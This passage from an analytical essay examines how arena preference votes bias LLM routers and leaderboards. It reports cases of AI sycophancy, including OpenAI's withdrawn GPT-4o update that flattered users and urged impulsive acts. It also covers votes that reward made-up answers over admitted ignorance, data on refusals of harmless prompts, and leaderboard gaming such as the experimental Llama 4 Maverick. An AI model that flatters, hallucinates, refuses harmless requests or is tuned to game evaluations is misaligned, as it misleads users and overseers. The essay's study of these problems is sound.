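On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, arena visitors favoured agreement most strongly, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that arena visitors may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's procedure may encourage people to think about values. The collections also contain different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the difference.

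When visitors made invalid claims but signalled that they were open to disagreement, the arena's margin in favour of agreement fell to −3.5 points, so they slightly preferred being challenged. But the overall margin rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the details. Gemini's grades matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples. But on real pairs of answers, two other language models agreed with Gemini only 54% and 61% of the time about which answer was more agreeable or whether the two were equal. With each of the three graders, the more agreeable answers had a positive margin on the arena, from 8.6 to 10.2 points. These are raw comparisons, so the more agreeable answers may have won partly because they were longer or came from better models.

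In experiments outside the arena, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, even though such validation could harm their judgment.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

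OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the update combined several changes, the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings would have done alone.

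The update's signal came from thumbs-up ratings, not arena votes. A thumbs-up rates one answer from a product the person has chosen to use, while an arena vote compares two anonymous answers. But both record whether the person who wrote the prompt liked the result, so a preference for agreeable answers could influence both. The update can't explain why P2L's router sent so many everyday prompts to ChatGPT-4o-latest, because the router experiment took place three months earlier.

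OpenAI's testing before the release had the same weakness as using an Arena score to judge a router trained on votes, because a test of whether people like a model is unlikely to expose a fault that people like. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment and released the update.

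### Refusals

Voters are much harsher on models that decline to answer than on models that disagree with them. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 arena battles with one prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled about 88% of the test answers correctly. Pasch then applied it to the whole dataset.

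An ethical refusal declines a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. A technical refusal declines because the model lacks the information or the ability to answer. An answer with a disclaimer mentions such a concern but still attempts the task. These are the results for each type:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie | Win against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
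| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 8 battles for every 51 they lost. On the leaderboard's scale, that is a gap of about 320 points, compared with 43 points for writing twice as much in the earlier example. After controlling for which models were competing, the length of the answers and their similarity to the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

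Refusals are rare, so the penalty has little effect on most models' overall scores. A model that made ethical refusals on an extra 5% of prompts would lose about 1.4 points of its overall win rate. The penalty can have a larger effect on a router that reads the prompt, because the router can learn which prompts provoke refusals and which models answer them anyway.

Voters were often right to mark refusals down. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, which included harmless jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts did somewhat better, but still won only 11% of battles and lost 43%. For requests that the tool classed as illicit, they won 15% and lost 34%, with the rest tied. So even when there was good reason to refuse, voters who chose a winner usually chose the other answer. That answer may still have been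 harmless, such as a safe partial answer or a more helpful refusal.

Win rates also varied with how a refusal was worded. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and those one standard deviation more similar to the prompt had a win rate 1.6 points higher. Pasch concludes that developers can reduce the penalty for refusing by giving reasons and alternatives.

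The penalty for technical refusals affects how well votes track correctness. When asked for today's gold price, a model without access to current data should say it doesn't know. If it invents a price instead, Pasch's classifier would count that as an ordinary answer. In an experiment on satisfaction with AI answers, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people liked genuine answers best, then made-up answers (hallucinations), and refusals least. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. If arena voters react the same way, their votes reward a model for guessing when it should admit that it doesn't know.

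Refusals seem to matter less consistently in ordinary use. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, objects that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment, and estimates the effect of refusals from chat logs instead. The same model may by chance refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from another, so Kireyev compared how often people sent another message in each case. Of 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect.

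These percentages aren't comparable with win rates, but the difference between the two settings makes sense. A battle often puts a refusal next to an answer, whereas someone in an ordinary chat sees only the refusal and may rephrase the request. A company that trained a router on votes could therefore overestimate how much refusals bother its customers. Refusals may also change what people ask. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena data to jointly model whether people submit a risky prompt and which answer they choose.

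### Which answers a voter can check

Despite these biases, votes do distinguish strong models from weak ones. In LMSYS's comparison with experts, voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13b in 81.2% of battles, and the two experts did so in 88.2% on average. The leaderboard formula converts these rates to gaps of about 254 and 349 points. The voters' mistakes made the gap look smaller but left the order unchanged, as random mistakes generally do. Mistakes that consistently favour one model's manner can reverse the order.

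Votes also match benchmark results to some extent. In *RSI Arena*, the models' ratings tracked their progress on benchmarks fairly well in the first round of voting but only weakly in the second. On LiveBench, P2L, which was trained only on votes, scored well above the average of the models it routes between, so voters must have rewarded correctness often enough for a router to learn something about it.

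How often voters can tell whether an answer is correct depends on the prompt. They can check arithmetic, run a short program, count whether a poem has the requested number of lines, or compare a summary with a text they supplied. They can also recognise a correct answer if they already know it. P2L rated o1-mini far more reliable than GPT-4o-mini on arithmetic, which suggests that voters do notice mistakes there. But voters don't always check the answers they could check, as the vote on the cake pans illustrates.

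For many requests, voters can only partly check the answer. The visitor who asked for five suggestions on writing software with fewer bugs could count the suggestions and, with some programming experience, judge whether they were sensible. They couldn't tell from the answer whether following the advice would reduce bugs. This limit matters less for a story or a poem.

People who ask about a quarrel or their own conduct may know the facts better than the model does, but they have a stake in the answer. Arena voters strongly prefer responses that agree with invalid moral claims, which suggests that votes on such questions are a poor guide to whether the advice was sound.

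Voters are least able to judge whether an answer is correct when they asked the question because they didn't know the answer, such as a question about a drug's side effects, another country's law or the details of a historical event. They have the same problem with a long proof they can't follow or a large program they don't run. Unless they look the answer up, as LMSYS's experts did, they can judge only whether it is clear, detailed and confident, and whether it fits what they already believe.

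## How a bias in the votes changes a router's choices

A voter compares two finished answers, but a router trained on the vote gets only the prompt and the names of the two models as input. It can learn that a certain model tends to win on a certain kind of prompt, but not that an answer won because of its headings. If that model usually adds headings to travel itineraries, and voters like them, the router will rate the model more highly for itineraries. Voters' taste for style therefore affects the router through each model's habits, while chance differences in style from one answer to the next only add noise.

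For a model M and a prompt q, the coefficient that a router learns is therefore a sum:

$$\xi_M(q)=\kappa_M(q)+\beta_M(q)$$

κ is the model's quality, meaning the coefficient it would have if every answer to the prompt had the same style, and β is its style bonus. Quality here differs from correctness because voters overlook some mistakes and enjoy being agreed with. A taste for agreement or a dislike of refusals could have its own term, which would affect the router in the same way as the style bonus.

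Giving each model its own bonus is a slight simplification, because LMSYS measures length as a relative difference between two answers, and these differences don't sum exactly. The relative difference between answers of 100 and 200 tokens is 0.33, as is the difference between answers of 200 and 400 tokens. These sum to 0.67, but the difference between answers of 100 and 400 tokens is 0.60.

The consequences below follow from the sum and the Bradley–Terry formula. The numbers are made up for illustration and don't come from an experiment.

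### Choosing between a strong and a weak model

A two-way router needs only the difference between two coefficients, which is the strong model's lead in quality plus its lead in style bonus. Suppose the lead in quality, in log-odds, is 0.2 on a request for film recommendations, 0.8 on a travel itinerary and 1.5 on a Python game. These are the strong model's chances of winning the vote under three assumptions about its style bonus:

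| Prompt | Lead in quality | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 on every prompt | Bonus of 1.0 on films only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 0.2 | 55.0% | 66.8% | 76.9% |
| Travel itinerary | 0.8 | 69.0% | 78.6% | 69.0% |
| Python game | 1.5 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 81.8% |

A bonus of 0.5 on every prompt raises all three predictions but leaves their order unchanged. The bonus therefore doesn't change the routing if the operator sets the threshold to send a target share of calls to the strong model, as Ong and colleagues advise. With a target of two calls in three, the itinerary and the Python game go to the strong model with or without the bonus.

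A fixed threshold is more vulnerable to the bias. At a threshold of 0.6, adding the bonus raises the number of prompts the router sends to the strong model from two to all three. The additional prompt is the film request, on which the strong model is hardly better.

An operator might set the threshold by deciding how much an improvement is worth. Zhang and colleagues' Meta-Router, for example, calls the expensive model when the expected gain in quality exceeds the extra cost multiplied by a number w, which the operator chooses. If every gain is overestimated, the router will call the expensive model too often at any given w.

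A bonus limited to one kind of prompt can make routing worse even when the share of strong calls is fixed. With a bonus of 1.0 on film prompts alone, the film request ranks above the itinerary. A router limited to two strong calls then uses them on the film request and the Python game, and the weak model writes the itinerary.

If people judged quality alone, the strong model would beat the weak one 55.0%, 69.0% and 81.8% of the time on the three prompts, which is 5.0, 19.0 and 31.8 points above an even chance. Sending the strong model the two prompts where it helps most would gain 50.8 points in total. The router's choices gain only 36.7, slightly less than the average of 37.2 from picking two prompts at random, although it still ranks the Python game as the prompt that most needs the strong model.

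A bonus of 1.0 is more than length alone would normally produce. With LMSYS's weight of 0.249 and the standard deviation of 0.33 assumed earlier, even an extremely long answer would gain only about 0.75 over a very short one. Refusals can have a larger effect. In Pasch's data, the penalty for ethical refusals is about 1.85 in log-odds. If the weak model often refuses one kind of request, the router will learn to send those requests elsewhere, even when the weak model is right to refuse.

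A bonus can vary between prompts because the models change their style or because voters' tastes change. *VisionArena*, which analyses 230,000 conversations with models that accept images, offers some evidence on tastes. Style strongly influenced votes on open-ended requests such as captions and humour. Two models tuned for style, Reka Flash and InternVL, did significantly better on these requests than on others. A router trained on such votes would favour these two models for captions and jokes, though it is debatable whether a joke's style can be separated from its quality.

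The bonus in RouteLLM's training data is an average over its whole group of strong models, so an operator who uses Claude 3 Opus as the strong model gets predictions that include this average bonus, whatever Opus's own style. Opus probably lost votes because of its style at the time, since style control raised it in the 2024 ranking.

### Choosing among many models

A router with many models, such as P2L, compares them on the same prompt, so a model's style bonus can change the router's choice even if the bonus is the same on every prompt. Suppose a terse model has a quality of 1.0 on a prompt and no style bonus, while a more polished model has a quality of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.4. The polished model's coefficient is 1.2, so the router chooses it, and it wins 55% of votes against the terse model. With equal styles, it would win only 45%.

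If the polished model gets the same bonus on every prompt, the router will choose it over the terse model whenever the terse model's lead in quality is less than 0.4. The router still picks the terse model when its lead is larger, so a wrong choice never loses more than 0.4 in quality, which is the difference between the two models' bonuses. At worst, the router passes over a model that would have won 60% of battles between answers of equal style. A bonus that every model shares does not affect the router's choices.

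Style therefore decides the router's choice most often when several models are nearly equal in quality. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are 25 points apart, which is less than the 43 points associated with writing twice as much. A larger routing pool also makes it more likely that some model is close to the best in quality and has a large style bonus.

Correcting for bias in the votes can change which model ranks first. In Scale AI's September 2025 ranking of 13 models, based on votes from its own chat application, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first without style control. After controlling for length, Markdown and loading time, GPT-5 Chat was first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth. A program that always called the top model would have switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 Chat. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

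Unexpectedly, voters tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a wait with careful work, but warns that some unmeasured factor might explain the pattern. Two versions of Claude Opus 4.1, one with extended thinking and one without, tied for second place in the uncorrected ranking. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version down to seventh and the other to fourth. If the effect is real, a router trained on these votes would favor models for responding slowly.

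A router that balances votes against speed or cost also depends on the size of a model's lead, like a router with a fixed threshold. Arena can set this balance separately for each kind of task. For multi-image edits, Arena gave more weight to speed, and Max answered 22 seconds sooner than the top-ranked gpt-image-2. If part of a slow model's lead comes from style, Max will trade speed for that style. Length has a similar effect on cost. Providers usually charge by the token, so an answer twice as long costs about twice as much to generate, and the operator pays for the length that won the model extra votes.

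### Training a router on adjusted votes

The regression behind style control suggests a way to keep the bonus out of a router's choices. Instead of fitting one fixed coefficient per model, a network like P2L's would estimate each model's quality from the prompt, while the measured style differences explain part of each vote:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B\mid q,z)=\sigma\Big(\kappa_A(q)-\kappa_B(q)+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

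A developer would first compute the style differences z between the two answers in each battle, then fit the network and the style weights γ together. A new prompt has no answers to measure yet, so the router would drop the style terms and choose the model with the highest κ. It would thus predict how people would vote if the models' answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose model A wins 53.7% of its battles with model B on travel itineraries, a lead of 0.15 in log-odds, and its answers are usually one standard deviation longer. Subtracting LMSYS's length weight of 0.249 from that lead puts A's quality about 0.10 below B's, so A would win only 47.5% of battles between equally long answers. A router trained on the raw votes picks A for itineraries, while one trained with the style terms picks B.

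Much of the necessary material is public. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from text battles held between 17 April and 25 July of that year, and developers can compute style differences from the answers. The largest P2L models were trained on more than ten times as many votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang published earlier votes, together with style measurements, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. LMArena's Arena-Rank software includes a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard.

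The weaknesses of the leaderboard's correction would carry over to the router. A single set of style weights still doesn't account for differences in voters' tastes between kinds of prompt. The network could output separate style weights for each prompt, as it does with coefficients, but it would need enough votes on each kind of prompt to estimate them. And where longer answers win because they set out useful working, the adjusted router will send too few maths prompts to the model that writes them.

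### Meta-Router's correction with golden labels

Meta-Router is the closest published method. It estimates Δ, the gap between preference labels and golden labels on each kind of prompt, instead of measuring style. It then adds Δ to every preference label and trains the router on the corrected and golden labels together.

Zhang and colleagues estimate Δ with a technique from causal inference called the R-learner, which treats the kind of label as if it were a medical treatment. Let o be the label on a prompt, and let t be 1 for a golden label and 0 for a preference. The method predicts both from the prompt and keeps only the errors, õ and t̃. It then looks for the function h that best explains one error by the other:

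$$\hat{\Delta}=\arg\min_{h}\sum_i\big(\tilde{o}_i-\tilde{t}_i\,h(q_i)\big)^2$$

If golden labels on questions about medication tend to be higher than predicted and preferences tend to be lower, h will be positive for those questions. Both kinds of label must be on a similar scale, so the researchers rescaled the golden labels to match the variance of the preferences. A second technique, the DR-learner, also worked, but the R-learner gave the best router in all their settings.

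Meta-Router can correct for a bias nobody has identified, including voters' preference for answers that agree with them, as long as the bias makes preferences differ from golden labels. Once those labels exist, it doesn't need the answers. Style adjustment requires no golden labels, but it corrects only for features someone chose to measure.

Applying Meta-Router to arena votes would be difficult because most golden labels cover exam-like questions that few visitors ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future version that keeps all the golden labels but uses preferences only on prompts similar to the ones those labels cover. If the golden labels came from exam questions, this version would probably discard most arena votes.

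### Whether any router uses adjusted votes

No published work appears to describe a router trained on style-adjusted votes. LMArena released a version of P2L-7B whose documentation defines the win probability by the difference between two coefficients, with no style term. This formula doesn't rule out style terms in training, since a router trained with them would drop them when predicting. But Frick and colleagues don't mention style terms when they describe P2L's training.

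There is even less evidence about Max. Arena's launch announcement does not mention an adjustment for style, and neither does its later account of how Max divides prompts between models. Arena may have made one without reporting it, since it has the answers, votes and software it would need.

Arena would have a reason to do so, because a router that maximises raw votes doesn't necessarily get the highest style-controlled score. That score has probably been the default on the text leaderboard since May 2025. In the earlier example, a router that chose the polished model would score about 35 points higher on the uncorrected leaderboard than one that chose the terse model, but 35 points lower with a perfect style correction. P2L came first in January 2025, before that change, so optimising raw votes suited the leaderboard at the time.

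### Whether a style bonus is an error

All of this assumes that style should not influence the choice of model, which is disputed. LMArena considers human preferences essential to building better AI and describes them as subjective, diverse and complex. It says its leaderboard is designed to show which models people prefer. On this view, a clear layout makes an answer better for a reader who likes one.

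Li and colleagues don't treat style as a simple error either, although they developed style control to correct for it. They imagine one model that writes accurate code in terse answers and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, attractive ones. They decline to say which is better, because each is stronger in one respect. Style control is meant to show the effects of substance and style separately. They add that what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation.

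Lai, Hu and Ye (2026) make a more direct case for preference in *RouteJudge*, which presents a website where people vote on answers from models chosen by competing routers. They argue that tests with fixed answers impose one idea of quality on requests that have several good answers. Two accurate translations can differ in tone, and two correct explanations can differ in detail. A router that does well against an answer key may therefore choose models whose answers people don't like. The website had collected only 109 votes by June 2026, so their case rests mainly on reasoning rather than vote data.

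That reasoning is strongest when both answers are factually valid, as in the examples Lai and colleagues give, and much weaker when a voter favours a wrong answer because it looks better. Lai and colleagues also stress that people differ, with some wanting short answers and others long explanations. This is a problem for routers trained on pooled votes. If 60% of voters prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, a router given only the prompt will choose the wordier model for everyone. To serve individual preferences, a router would need information about the person asking.

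Critics of preference votes want routers to choose the model that is most likely to be right. Surge AI makes this argument about arena votes in general. Zhang and colleagues make the narrower claim that golden labels are arguably a more reliable measure of quality in fields that require professional knowledge, such as healthcare, science and programming. Scale AI, which runs a rival leaderboard, still ranks models by votes but considers it crucial to separate style from substance to measure what the models can do.

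Removing the effect of style from the votes wouldn't satisfy those who want correctness, because the router would still learn from voters who missed a factual error or liked being agreed with. The adjusted router would also sometimes fail to choose the answer people like best, a drawback for anyone who thinks preference is the goal.

Arena conflates preference with capability when it says that Max, which learned from votes, sends each prompt to the "most capable model". Preference is a reasonable proxy for capability on some requests but a poor one on others.

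For stories, poems, jokes and most casual conversation, preference is a sensible goal and the style bonus should probably stay, because the person who asked will read the answer and can judge whether they like it. The same applies when choosing between two correct explanations, since the easier one to read is more useful.

Correctness should come first when a mistake would do harm that the reader can't see at the time, as with advice on a drug dose, a tax return or a program that other people will run. It should also come first when no person reads the answer. For example, if a company uses a language model to extract dates from contracts for a database, headings and a friendly tone don't help and may cause errors. Votes can help with such tasks only if a check against golden labels has shown that the votes agree with correctness on similar prompts.

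Adjusted votes would be most useful to an operator who controls the style of the answers. Suppose a company tells every model in its routing pool to reply in plain text and in fewer than 100 words. A model that won arena votes with long, well-formatted answers would lose most of the bonus it got from that style. Even if the company cares only about what its customers like, it needs coefficients without that bonus to predict which model they will prefer. Scale AI found a related problem with o3 and o4-mini, which didn't consistently format their answers when called through OpenAI's API. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth. In an application that displays only plain text, the models ranked above o3 would lose much of the advantage that formatting had given them.

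## Leaderboard gaming and the votes that routers learn from

Developers can find out what arena voters like, and a high place on the leaderboard is valuable publicity, so some have adapted the models they enter, or how they enter them, to get higher scores. This can mislead people who read the ranking without making a router worse, because a router like P2L is trained on individual votes rather than the published scores. The router is harmed only if the votes, or the model names attached to them, misrepresent the models it can call.

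The most detailed criticism comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the arena, so they had a stake in the result. Arena, then called LMArena, published a point-by-point reply.

### Private tests and the best of several scores

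Developers can test unreleased models on the arena under code names and see the results privately. To estimate how often they did this, Singh and colleagues wrote a program that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private models from Meta on the text arena, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its origin. For example, the arena's own experimental P2L routers answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, presumably depending on which model they had called.

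A developer who tests several variants can release the one with the highest score. That score will tend to be too high even if every voter was honest, because the variant that comes first has probably had some luck. If N variants all have the true score μ, and each measurement has a standard error of σ, the expected highest score is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]=\mu+c_N\,\sigma$$

The factor c_N is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. With ten equally good variants and a standard error of 10 points, the winner looks about 15 points better than it is. The leaderboard formula converts that gap into an apparent win rate of 52.2% in decided battles against an identical model.

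Singh and colleagues demonstrated this kind of luck by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the scores don't really differ because their margins of error overlap, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained 17 points by chance.

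The two sides disagree about how much developers gain in practice. Singh and colleagues report the gain in their simulation as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that such numbers depend on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 17.7 points, and using the exact factor of 2.25 gives 14. So the estimates are fairly close when the variants are equally good.

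The larger figures are possible only if the variants differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes, which gives its measured score a standard error of about 6. The highest measured score will be about 32 points above the average variant's true score, and about 29 of those points will reflect a real difference in quality. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, since a developer who tests many variants can rank above a better developer who tests only one. Arena considers it good that testing helps developers find their best model.

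For a router, Arena's view is closer to the truth, provided that people can call the variant the developer chose. Voters do prefer that variant, so its votes are accurate evidence of preference. Only the part of the score that comes from luck can distort the training data, and new votes soon dilute it. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes between evenly matched models. If those votes overrated the winner by 15 points, another 1,200 votes after its release would halve the error, and 10,800 new votes would reduce it to about 1.5 points. Outside developers may never see the lucky votes, because Singh and colleagues found that the organisers remove private battles from the data they publish.

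RouteLLM is more exposed to inflated scores because it sorts models into tiers by Arena score. Suppose a model gains 15 points by luck and moves from the third tier, which counts as weak, to the second, which counts as strong. Its battles against weak models, previously excluded, enter the training data as strong-versus-weak examples, and its battles against strong models drop out. The model is no better than before, so it will lose to weak models more often than a typical strong model would. The router will therefore underestimate how much strong models help, even though no one cast a false vote.

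In its reply, Arena said that if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, it planned to mark some scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 8 September, is broader and keeps every anonymously tested model's score preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. Developers can still test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked for an end to withdrawals and a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena says that its rules for unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many as the site has capacity for.

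### Unequal numbers of votes

Singh and colleagues also estimated each developer's share of the arena's data from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. These are the shares by type of licence, with the number of proprietary models inferred from the total:

| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
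| Open-weight (anyone can download it, with some restrictions on use) | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

Arena objected to a claim that open-source models had only 8.8% and gave 40.9% as the official figure for all open models. The two open categories in the table total 38.6%, so the two sides' figures differ little when both count the same models.

Part of the imbalance arises because the site shows some models more often than others. On 31 January 2025, an unreleased Google model code-named enigma appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers collected, or 34%. The highest daily rate for a model from Reka, a much smaller company, was 3.3%. These rates are imprecise because the daily samples were small. Arena replied that it favours the best models, whichever company made them.

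Another part comes from retiring models. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues counted 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models as retired. Under the September 2025 policy, LMArena keeps a public list of every model it has retired from battles.

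Neither practice makes any vote false. Arena reweights battles so that uneven sampling doesn't bias its scores, but reweighting doesn't add data on models that were rarely shown. SQL makes up 0.6% of arena prompts, so a model with 50,000 votes would have about 300 on SQL. Those votes alone would measure its strength on SQL with a standard error of about 20 points. A model with 3,000 votes would have about 18 on SQL, and the standard error would be about 82 points. P2L can make more precise estimates because its network also learns from related prompts and from votes on other models. But those other models' votes won't reveal that a rarely shown model is unusually good at SQL.

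The selection effect can also occur inside a router that compares many models. If ten models are equally good on SQL and each prediction has an independent error of 20 points, the model with the highest prediction will look about 31 points better than it is. Choosing that model does no harm if all ten cost the same, but if it is expensive, the router may pay for an advantage that doesn't exist.

A router's predictions are less certain for models with few votes, so errors could often rank those models first. Training may prevent this by keeping its predictions for them close to those for a typical model, but the router will then seldom choose a model with few votes, even for prompts on which that model is the best.

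Retiring models creates a further gap because the prompts keep changing. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left the arena in 2023 has few votes on them. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues removed one model just as the mix of tasks began to change. The final ranking of all four differed from the ranking when every model stayed.

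A router whose coefficients depend on the prompt avoids some of this problem because it doesn't average over tasks. But it still has to extrapolate a retired model's performance on tasks that rarely came up while the model was in the arena. This matters mainly for open-weight models, which people can keep using long after the arena stops showing them.

Outside developers may also lack a large share of the battles between current models if Arena still leaves those with unreleased models out of the data it publishes. Under the 2025 policy, at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

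### What arena data is worth to a model's developer

A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt the arena sends to it. When another company hosts the model, its developer may be limited to public data or to requesting 20% of the data on its models. Past prompts help predict future ones. In a sample of single-turn conversations with Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A router trained on old votes will also receive some familiar prompts on the arena, though probably not enough to explain P2L's success there.

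To estimate the value of arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters. The versions differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena visitors. The researchers also tested all three on MMLU:

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
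|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, which would add about 200 points under the leaderboard formula. Arena replied that the experiment doesn't show such a gain on the arena, because it used a fixed set of prompts and a language model as the judge. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect. The gain may also be partly real, since training on real requests could have made the model more useful to the people who write them.

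The MMLU scores matter more for a router meant to choose correct answers. The judge came to favor the model far more on arena prompts, but the model did not get more exam questions right. If voters reacted in the same way, the votes would shift towards models whose developers had more arena data, and so would the choices of a router trained on those votes. A router developer who had checked that votes agreed with golden labels would need to check again after the models in the pool changed.

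Sampling can reinforce this advantage. The site samples high-scoring models more often, so a model that gains points through training on arena data appears in more battles, and its developer receives more prompts to train on.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena score of 1,417, which ranked second on the leaderboard behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison first took this for the released model's score, then corrected himself after noticing that Meta had attributed it to an "experimental chat version".

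The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second without style control and fifth with it. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder warns that score differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place difference may exaggerate the gap between the two versions.

LMArena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In these battles, the model wrote longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy was not what it expected from developers, and that it was updating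 the policy.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta described the model as a chat-optimised version, one of several it had been experimenting with. The article points out that the arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had entered the model with "Experimental" in its name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. He said the uneven quality people noticed came from services that had not yet set up the new models properly.

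Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which also reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* connects the case with private testing, describing an unnamed developer that tested 27 variants before one of its models appeared in second place.

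### Votes for a version that users cannot call

The first harm to a router in a case like Maverick's is that it learns from votes on one model but sends prompts to another. If a developer trains a router on the experimental version's votes and connects the name to the released model, the router will send it prompts for which voters would prefer another model's answers, even though the votes were accurate for the experimental version. This would happen most often on the kinds of prompt where the special tuning had helped most.

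A developer can fix this by keeping the two versions separate and leaving out any model that isn't in the routing pool. Battles against the experimental version still help compare its opponents with each other. The fix works only if the arena records exactly which version answered. Singh and colleagues warn that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to match the one behind the public API.

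Under the September 2025 policy, the leaderboard includes only models that people can download, call through an API or use in a public service. A model like the experimental Maverick could now be listed only if its developer released it. But LMArena lets developers choose a system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the visitor's message. A developer could use this prompt to request longer answers or a warmer tone. A company that calls the same model without the prompt may get answers that would have won fewer votes.

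A mismatch can also arise without any attempt to game the ranking. The name ChatGPT-4o-latest refers to whichever version OpenAI currently offers under it, and Willison calls it risky to build software on because it can change without warning. Singh and colleagues found three dated versions on the arena, from November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025. A router trained on votes for the November version that called ChatGPT-4o-latest in April would have been using a different model from the one people voted on.

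### Sincere votes for a tuned manner

The second harm remains even if the developer releases exactly the model that won the votes. If Meta had published the experimental Maverick, its long, heavily formatted answers would still have won votes, and people using a router could have received the same kind of answers. The voters honestly recorded what they liked, so a program that looks for suspicious voting would find nothing to remove.

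Style control only partly helps. It moved the experimental version from second to fifth, still far above the released version, which ranked 32nd. The two versions may also have differed in real quality, but the model fell further when Chen and colleagues later controlled for tone and emoji as well, which suggests that the original four features had missed some of its appeal. Developers can also respond to a leaderboard that corrects for length and headings by tuning for something else that voters like.

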